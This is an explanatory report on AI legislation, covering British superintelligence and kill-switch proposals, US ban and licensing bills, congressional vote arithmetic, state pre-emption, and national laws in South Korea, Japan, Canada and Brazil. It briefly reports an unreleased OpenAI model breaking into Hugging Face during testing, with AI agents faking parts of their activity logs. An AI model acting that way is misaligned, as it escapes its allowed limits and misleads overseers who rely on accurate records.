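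### Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a private member's bill that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group's online copy of the text, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to defeat, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

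This definition doesn't depend on how clever the system is compared with people, or on how much computing power went into it. A system that could paralyse the police would qualify even if it were worse than people at most other work. The drawback is that nobody could safely wait for proof, since a system that had visibly defeated the police would already be out of control. The bill therefore also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

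- Resources: chiefly computing power for AI. The Home Secretary could put large suppliers on a public register. They would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and, as far as they know, for what.
- Skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid "material" improvements in these skills.
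- Accelerants: research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely, starting with automated AI research. Pursuing one intentionally would be a crime.

Anyone who tried to develop superintelligence, or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of the model. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

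The same penalties apply to automated AI research, where the bill comes closest to banning what leading companies already do. Anthropic's Claude models do most of the work in about a quarter of the company's research tasks, under human supervision. Under the bill, such work would be a crime in Britain if AI shaped the aims or methods of the research and no person had approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could comply by having staff sign off every stage, but those approvals could become a formality as AI does more of the research.

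Inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could suspend work if they reasonably believed someone was breaking the law, and could issue an emergency direction even if nobody was breaking it. A direction would last up to six months. The Home Secretary could renew it repeatedly, without a parliamentary vote, after giving Parliament written reasons.

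Much of the bill's effect would depend on ministers, who would choose the precautions and could set tests for a "material" improvement. They would do this through regulations that take effect unless either House objects. Ministers would have to publish the threats that each precaution addresses and review that assessment at least every six months. A minister who disliked the law could write weak precautions, but the ban itself would remain.

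ControlAI's copy of the text also contains a cross-reference error. The fine for ignoring the precautions refers to section 13(7), which covers when the minister reviews an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. A committee could easily correct this.

The offences cover only activity in the United Kingdom, so they would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not a company that trained a model entirely in Texas. To address this gap, the bill would require the minister to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, hold an international meeting of ministers at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating aims. British law cannot make other countries agree, but the reports would give MPs a fixed occasion each year to ask what ministers had tried.

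The bill is hard to reconcile with the government's policy of regulating most AI where people use it, and the government did not accept it. The Commons listed the second reading for Friday 13 November 2026, but private members' bills compete for few Fridays, and those low on the list often get no debate. The government's plans of 30 November still included no ban on superintelligence.

### The "kill switch" amendment

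Sobel had also proposed a narrower power in an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down, as a last resort, in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

The amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", an AI system that escaped its developer and disabled hospitals, but had no effect on international stability, might not count.

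Proposing the kill switch as an amendment to a government bill gave it a better route into law than a private member's bill would have, since ministers find time for their own bills. But ministers also control the majority that decides on amendments, and they rejected it. The bill had reached the House of Lords by October, when Kanishka Narayan promised that the government would propose its own amendments on AI incidents.

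A shutdown order for a data centre could cut off thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the emergency, and it would not affect a model running on American computers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The act would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

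It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, a much larger category. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that this generally means a system trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that total. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably passed the threshold, so the pause would affect ordinary commercial models as well as the most powerful new ones. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

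During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. Without an exception for repairs, a developer could not retrain a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Companies normally gain when a new regulator is slow to start work, but this condition would cleverly give them a reason to want it running quickly.

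After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and obtain final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Sanders and Casar, like Sobel, therefore try to stop development before a system meets the main definition of superintelligence.

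In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose that people who recklessly break some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and that others could face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty".

### SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER

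Three other proposals would let companies keep developing frontier AI under federal supervision. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

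In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found the same basic structure in all three proposals. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The table adds a fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November.

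| Bill | Who tests | Main condition for release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting government safety standards | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Government approval | The government, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard | The government; in July's version, the commerce secretary |
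| American AI Security | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Following the NSA's recommendations | The government, if it finishes its review in time |

Private testing organisations may find it easier to recruit staff than government agencies do, because they can pay more. But a company that chooses and pays its own tester has some influence over it. FRONTIER would have the government license the testers, which would reduce that influence but not remove it. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under his bill, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by default, whereas under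 the Sanders and Casar pause they would stay blocked.

The timing of testing also matters, because a rule that starts at public release would miss the months in which a company may use its strongest model to build the next one. Such a rule would not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, which was unreleased at the time. SAFE AI would apply to models before a company used them internally.

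SAFE AI is also the first of these proposals to deal directly with recursive self-improvement in companies that remain free to develop AI. The federal testing centre could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources are used to develop it, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits of such research.

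The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its duties would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 July 2027, those duties would start in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, it would grow about twelvefold in those 18 months.

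The July text of FRONTIER would require three sets of rules within 180 days, including the licensing rules for testers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). This faster schedule would leave the government less time to find qualified testers and consult companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines danger in more measurable terms than the bans do. Under the bill, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development if a company's actions presented an "imminent" risk of this kind. "Imminent" may be harder to apply than the casualty and damage thresholds when a danger builds up over years.

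Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would not cover the incident that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

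### The Trump administration's position

President Trump prefers voluntary arrangements. Under Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, developers can choose to let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, MeriTalk reports. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. In September Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and told the UN General Assembly that the United States would stay ahead of China.

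The accord that Trump and six companies signed that month was also voluntary but left room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

The administration has since become more demanding. In September Trump announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The force, which officials now call the White House SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as a formal version of what the administration already does.

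If they are right, Congress and the president disagree less about whether the government should check models than about whether a law should require those checks. An informal system can move quickly, and the SI Force set its deadline without waiting for Congress. But the president can also relax the system for a favoured company or abandon it, and a company that refuses to take part breaks no federal law.

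### Votes in the Congress that sits from January 2027

Republicans will have 44 senators and at least 173 representatives, and Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Three House seats are not yet assigned to either party in the count by Lau and colleagues. The table assumes that every Democrat supports an AI bill and that every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
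|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 Republicans there instead of 31.

Absences make an override easier, because the rule is two-thirds of those voting. Let *x* be the number of Republican senators who vote to override and *a* the number who stay away. The votes in favour must be at least twice the votes against:

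56 + *x* ≥ 2(44 − *x* − *a*), which simplifies to 3*x* + 2*a* ≥ 32

If every senator voted, overriding the veto would take 11 Republican votes. It could also succeed with no Republican votes if 16 Republicans stayed away. Absences don't help to end a filibuster, which takes three-fifths of all sitting senators.

Democrats could also defect, and if five Democratic senators opposed a bill, overriding a veto would take 16 Republicans instead of 11. The House is no easier in practice. Obernolte, Maloy, Moran and Lawler have each helped to lead a bill on frontier AI, but an override would need 31 House Republicans, and some of these four might not vote against a president of their own party.

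Overcoming the filibuster is more realistic. Four Republican senators could be enough to send Trump a bill, which would at least force him to sign it or publicly veto it. In an Associated Press poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump might still veto a strong bill, so Democrats may settle for one he would sign.

### What Congress can do despite a veto threat

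Members of Congress can attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, usually the annual defence bill. In January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of that bill, the only override of his first term. In November 2026, members were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the latest defence bill. One proposal would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. According to Lau and colleagues, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions.

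Chip controls are easier to attach to other bills than a licensing system for AI models, because many Republicans already see the controls as national security policy. The controls affect long-term AI security by slowing rival developers, but they do not make American models safer.

Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers as of May. None had shipped by then. Four days later, the department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. Newspapers had been reporting on the company for weeks, so the committee may not have caused the decision, but it did publish records held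 by the executive.

From January, Democratic chairs could ask AI companies for test results and incident reports in the same way. Subpoenas to companies are likely to work better than subpoenas to officials, because a president can claim officials' documents are privileged and also directs the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress.

It is not yet settled who would run these investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying to keep the subject for their own committees. A special committee could build expertise, while existing committees already have staff and control over bills. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to work on bills and advise Congress quickly after AI incidents, though a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

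Congress can also forbid the executive to spend money on a policy. The GUARDRAILS Act, a Senate bill from March 2026, would cancel Trump's order against state AI laws and bar federal funds from being used to carry it out, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216*. Trump could veto that bill if it passed on its own. If Congress put the funding ban in a yearly spending bill, he could veto it only by risking a partial government shutdown. But the ban would usually expire with the funding year, and a spending bill can't make a president enforce a safety policy well.

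### The fight over state laws

The hardest question in these negotiations has been whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tied a weaker version to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the provision from the bill. The Senate clearly rejected blocking state rules without replacing them with federal ones, but some of the 99 senators may still support other forms of pre-emption.

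The GUARDRAILS Act would cancel an executive order that Trump issued in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that states kept passing AI laws anyway.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have set federal duties for large developers in exchange for a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Software industry groups supported the draft. Unions and consumer groups objected to blocking state laws, and Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic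 commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for "productive dialogue".

The trade would have affected laws already in force. Trahan's office said the trade would bring under federal law the subjects that frontier safety laws cover in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, that bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

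The argument is about whether federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules. If a federal law allowed 30 days to report a critical safety incident, a ceiling would override California's 15-day deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and apply the 30-day deadline in states with no rule.

Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules reasonably argue that, because a company trains one frontier model for the whole country, the strictest state can set the rules for people who have no vote there. The company may also have to file different reports about the same model in several states. But most of the binding American rules on frontier safety are now in state laws. Giving them up makes sense only if the federal replacement is at least as strong and the government enforces it.

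In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own version of the trade. They wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and pre-emption of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of campaign groups responded with a letter, published by ARI (2026), urging senators not to give up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

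By late November the House proposals had moved towards setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Trahan proposed that FRONTIER should override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The summer's break-ins and the Democrats' election victory are both plausible reasons for the shift.

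A federal limit on state AI rules may come up again if Democrats need Republican votes. A narrow limit, for example one that only stops states from requiring duplicate reports, might win over a few senators without weakening state safety standards.

### Objections to the bills

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins. Sanders and Casar changed their own definition within three weeks. Their 3 September definition covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it could have banned AI that was only as good as people. When they introduced the bill, it covered AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to the sponsors' statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions leave open whether the comparison is with an average person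 or an expert, which is a serious gap because people could go to prison for breaking the law.

Casar answers this partly by pointing to the precursor characteristics, which regulators could test for directly. But these may cover too much. AI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had already faked parts of their activity logs, so a ban on models that can deceive humans might apply to models that exist now. Sobel's precursor skills could also cover too much. Training a model to write better software will often make it better at hacking, so strict precautions could restrict ordinary progress in programming.

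A computing threshold is much clearer, but it measures how much computing power was used in training, not how dangerous the model is. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power, so the American bill lets the new department revise the threshold. No single definition solves all of these problems, but a threshold works best for deciding which models the government should test. The government can then use the test results to decide which models it should stop.

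The second objection is that restrictions would help rivals abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He would instead slow the most dangerous work, for example by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

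Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. He and Sanders replied that their bill would require the government to pursue a worldwide ban and use tools such as export controls to stop other countries from going ahead. Sanders argued that it was irresponsible to let companies advance the technology when their own leaders admit they are losing control of it.

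That answer is strong for the ban but weaker for the pause. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains little by building it first. The pause, however, would also stop work on controllable models with medical, commercial or military uses. If China did not stop too, a pause of a year or more could erase an American lead measured in months. A slower pace with government tests would sacrifice less, but would also give less protection if the danger came sooner than expected.

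Emergency powers carry a risk at home too. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suggested that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad rule-making and shutdown powers. He was discussing a draft bill from Anthropic with weaker enforcement than FRONTIER. A time limit, written reasons and a right to go to court would make such abuse harder. Sobel's bill includes the first two for emergency directions, and Jacobs's office promises "due process" in the SAFE AI Act.

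Some observers think the bans are mainly signals. Before the Sanders and Casar bill was introduced, Forkast described it as more of a "legislative marker" than a near-term threat to companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

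The sponsors say they want a law. Casar answered Amodei's November proposals by saying that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better." A bill that fails can still matter if others take up its ideas. The later SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor, would limit automated research, one of the dangers that Sanders and Casar wanted to ban. But Amodei and the AI Security Institute were also worried about automated research, so the similarity doesn't show that their proposed ban influenced the later bill.

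The bills now before Congress will lapse when the next Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and look for new supporters. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House ban, wants the ban on the party's agenda from the first day.

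## National AI laws already passed and who shaped them

National legislatures have passed a few general AI laws. South Korea's National Assembly passed one in December 2024, and Japan's parliament passed another in May 2025. Canada's government had introduced a bill earlier, but it lapsed in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Where an early draft and a final text both exist, comparing them shows what legislators changed.

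### How South Korea merged 19 bills

South Korean legislators received their first general AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a merged version built on the principle "permit first, regulate later". The National Human Rights Commission recommended removing that principle, and the science ministry eventually did. The bill expired anyway when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

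APC (2025), a network of digital rights groups that favours stricter rules, says the science ministry actually wrote much of the text. In the next Assembly, every member of the ruling People Power Party signed an AI bill by Jung Jeom-sik, which APC regards as effectively the government's own. The bill kept most of the earlier wording. A bill introduced by a Korean legislator can therefore be one that a ministry drafted.

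The opposition Democratic Party held a majority in the Assembly and had its own bills, including one by Jo Incheol (Asia Business Daily, *Jo Incheol*). It could have tried to write a much stricter law, but both parties mainly wanted to support the AI industry. The science committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024, merged 19 bills after two subcommittee meetings and approved the result on 26 November.

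The merged bill still differed from the government's version. APC lists these changes, among others:

- The science ministry gained the power to investigate suspected violations and order companies to stop or correct them.
- People affected by AI gained the right to file complaints.
- The assessment of schoolchildren joined the list of "high-impact" uses, for which companies have extra duties.
- AI for defence or national security fell outside the law, at the request of the National Intelligence Service.

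The investigation power and the defence exemption matter most for long-term security, and members argued about both in the Judiciary Committee on 17 December. Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected that the original bills had not contained the investigation power, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. APC welcomed the power but gives the same account, which is good evidence that the power was added while the Assembly was working on the bills. The ministry may still have asked for it in private.

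Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party feared that the government could use a decree to exempt almost anything by calling it defence. President Yoon Suk-yeol had declared martial law two weeks earlier, and Kim said legislators' locations had been tracked during the crisis. Kim asked whether the exemption would cover such tracking. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that a later law could deal with defence.

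A culture ministry official then asked for a rule requiring developers to disclose a list of their training data. Yoo answered that the acting president had settled the matter that morning and that the official seemed to have ignored the hierarchy. The ministries' disagreement would probably have stayed private if they had written the law alone.

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The law had cross-party support even though members had impeached Yoon only 12 days earlier and the parties were fighting over most other issues.

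### What the Korean law requires of frontier developers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Articles 13 to 25 support the AI industry, including research, start-ups and data centres (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). Article 32 sets safety duties for the most powerful models.

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists three conditions that a model has to meet. It must have been trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, be state of the art, and be capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. The computing threshold is ten times the one in the Sanders and Casar bill.

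Developers of such models must manage risks throughout a model's life and update their risk assessments every quarter. Risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Developers must also report any safety incident, including loss of control, to the science ministry within 24 hours of learning about it. Their report on how they resolved the incident is due within 15 days, the same limit California sets for a first report.

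The executive wrote most of these details. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Assembly left the computing threshold to a decree, and much of the rest comes from the decree and from ministry guidelines that are not legally binding. Under this delegation model, legislators required a minimum standard but let the executive decide how high to set it. A government that wanted to exempt a new Korean model could raise the threshold without a vote.

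*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls computing thresholds blunt and prefers oversight of how systems perform. The three-part test partly addresses this criticism by exempting large but harmless models, though it still misses dangerous models below the threshold. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the threshold covers only "a very limited set of advanced models".

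The Act may also not cover models that a company doesn't release, even very large ones. Eichen defines an AI developer under the Act as one that both develops and provides AI. On that reading, the Act might not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

South Korea's AI law provides for light enforcement. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 at the exchange rate used in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). California's maximum for frontier developers is about 50 times as high. According to APC, a company that neglects its duties for high-impact AI is fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem.

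The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The Assembly gave the ministry a power that could support routine inspections, but the ministry plans to use it mostly after serious harm. The ministry's power to stop violations is also narrower than an emergency power, because it may not help against a dangerous model whose developer has followed the rules.

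The Act gave the country's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which its British counterpart lacks. The institute had opened in November 2024, a month before the vote. But the Act provides only that the minister "may" operate it, so a minister who lost interest could easily shrink it.

### Korean amendments since the vote

South Korea's legislators amended the AI Basic Act before it took effect. On 30 December 2025 they merged nine more bills into a first amendment, which mostly gave a legal basis to changes the government had already announced, such as a new name for the presidential AI committee, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025).

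Members were more independent in the summer of 2026, when they introduced another nine amendments in about six weeks. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes two that bear directly on security. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wants companies to decide in advance what an AI agent may do, and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

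Kim Hyun's proposal came on 25 June, before OpenAI disclosed its break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it. Kim Sung-won's came on 3 August, after the disclosure.

Another amendment by Kim Hyun, which requires government-funded projects to share their AI training data, advanced quickly. The science committee approved it on 22 September, according to SBS's *김현 대표 발의한 'AI·데이터 혁신 3법' 과방위 통과*. The cabinet approved it three weeks later, and it will take effect in April 2027, according to *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026). Sharing data has few opponents, so the amendment's quick progress is weak evidence of how members would treat a costly safety rule.

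The presidential committee counted 477 bills mentioning AI between the start of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous four-year term. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* gives the committee's breakdown of 274 of them:

| Purpose | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | 102 | 37% |
| Spreading the use of AI | 90 | 33% |
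| Developing AI | 67 | 24% |
| Safety and trust | 15 | 5% |

Some bills on misuse may deal with severe dangers, but few legislators have made the safety of AI systems themselves the main purpose of a bill.

On 6 November 2026 the committee responded to the large number of bills with a government-wide framework. Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. They should legislate against harmful side effects at once when a danger to life, health or basic rights is confirmed and existing law clearly leaves a gap. This test is reasonable for deepfakes but poorly suited to dangers that nobody can confirm until it is too late. The framework guides ministries, and legislators can still introduce their own bills.

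Defence and national security are an exception, and the committee wants a separate law for them. That law is still only a plan, nearly two years after Yoo told the Judiciary Committee that it could follow. Members introduced a defence AI bill in January 2026, but it was meant to make it easier for the armed forces to use AI. The presidential committee has also set up a task force on superintelligence, which is due to identify ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

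South Korea's government remains wary of anything that might delay the AI industry. In September, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected calls to slow AI down, arguing that the country was in no position to do so, according to 이 (2026), in *안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과*.

### Government bills in Japan and Canada

Japan's government wrote its own AI bill and submitted it in February 2025, and both houses had passed it by the end of May. The governing coalition had lost its lower-house majority the previous October, so it needed opposition votes. It probably got them easily because the bill required so little of companies.

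Japan's AI law makes AI a national priority and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister's office. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that the government can investigate misuse, publish companies' names and recommend corrections. The law sets no duties based on computing power, imposes no penalties and doesn't let the government order a company to stop running a system. Publicity may still influence companies that depend on their reputation in Japan, but it would do little to sway a developer that thought the recommendation was wrong.

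Canada's government proposed a more ambitious law but failed to pass it. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. "High-impact" systems would have had to meet safety and human rights standards, and some reckless uses of AI would have become crimes. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. This emergency power would have been stronger than South Korea's because the minister could have used it without finding a violation.

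However, the bill left ministers to define "high-impact" later by regulation, so members of the House of Commons were debating duties without knowing who would have them. In late 2023, while a committee was already studying the bill, the government proposed extensive amendments, including rules for general-purpose AI. The committee had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, and the bill lapsed.

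By February 2026, Canadian legislators were questioning the minister for AI about future rules. The lapsed Bill C-27 may still have had some influence abroad. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, points out that South Korea's Act has articles similar to those in both the Canadian bill and the EU AI Act. But many drafts from those years took a risk-based approach, so the similarity doesn't prove that Korean legislators copied from Canada.

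### A Senate bill in Brazil and inquiries in Australia

Senate President Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which a commission of legal experts had drafted. A temporary Senate committee reviewed it alongside other AI bills and developed alternative versions, and the Senate approved the resulting text in December 2024. Like the EU AI Act, the bill would apply stricter rules to riskier systems. It would also create a regulator and require reports of serious security incidents.

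The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee in May 2025 and began public hearings that June. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill has to go back to the Senate. The Inter-Parliamentary Union still listed the bill as under discussion in May 2026, but its list isn't always current. It described Canada's bill as active more than a year after that bill had lapsed.

Australia's parliament has investigated AI, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union's list includes no general AI law from Australia. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended legislation on high-risk uses of AI. Three months later, a joint committee that audits public spending found that government departments were adopting AI inconsistently and often couldn't explain decisions made with it. The joint committee called for a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI.

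### Comparing the cases

| Country | Origin of the main text | What the legislature did | Security provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 19 members' bills, with strong influence from the science ministry | Merged them, and added investigations, corrective orders and a defence exemption | Duties above a computing threshold, incident reports, orders to stop violations |
| Japan | Government bill | Passed it in about three months | Investigations and recommendations only |
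| Canada | Government bill | Let it lapse in committee | Would have allowed orders to stop dangerous high-impact systems |
| Brazil | Senate bill by legal experts | Senate revised and passed it; Chamber held hearings | Would require incident reports and create a regulator |
| Australia | No general bill listed | Held two inquiries | None from the inquiries |

Five cases are too few to show whether laws from legislators are stronger than laws from ministries. South Korea's law contains more than Japan's, but much of its text came from a ministry, and Canada's government bill would have given ministers a stronger power to stop AI systems than either law. The countries also differ in their industries, constitutions and balance of parties, any of which could also explain why their laws differ.

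The cases are more useful for testing claims that something always happens. Japan and Canada both had minority governments when they proposed their bills, yet Japan's passed in three months and Canada's died after two and a half years. A government can therefore pass an AI law without a secure majority, and the lack of one doesn't by itself explain why Canada's bill failed. South Korea shows that an opposition majority doesn't necessarily produce a strict law.

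Comparing the government-backed Korean bill with the final Act gives stronger evidence than any comparison between countries, because the industry, constitution and parties were the same for both texts. It suggests that legislators made the law easier to enforce but accepted a large exemption for defence. Researchers could do the same in Brazil by comparing the Senate's text with the experts' draft and with whatever the Chamber passes.

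### What the EU AI Act leaves to national parliaments

National parliaments in the European Union have less reason to write general AI laws. The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, so they don't have to pass its rules again. They also can't freely add their own requirements for the same products, because the Act is meant to create one set of rules for the whole EU market.

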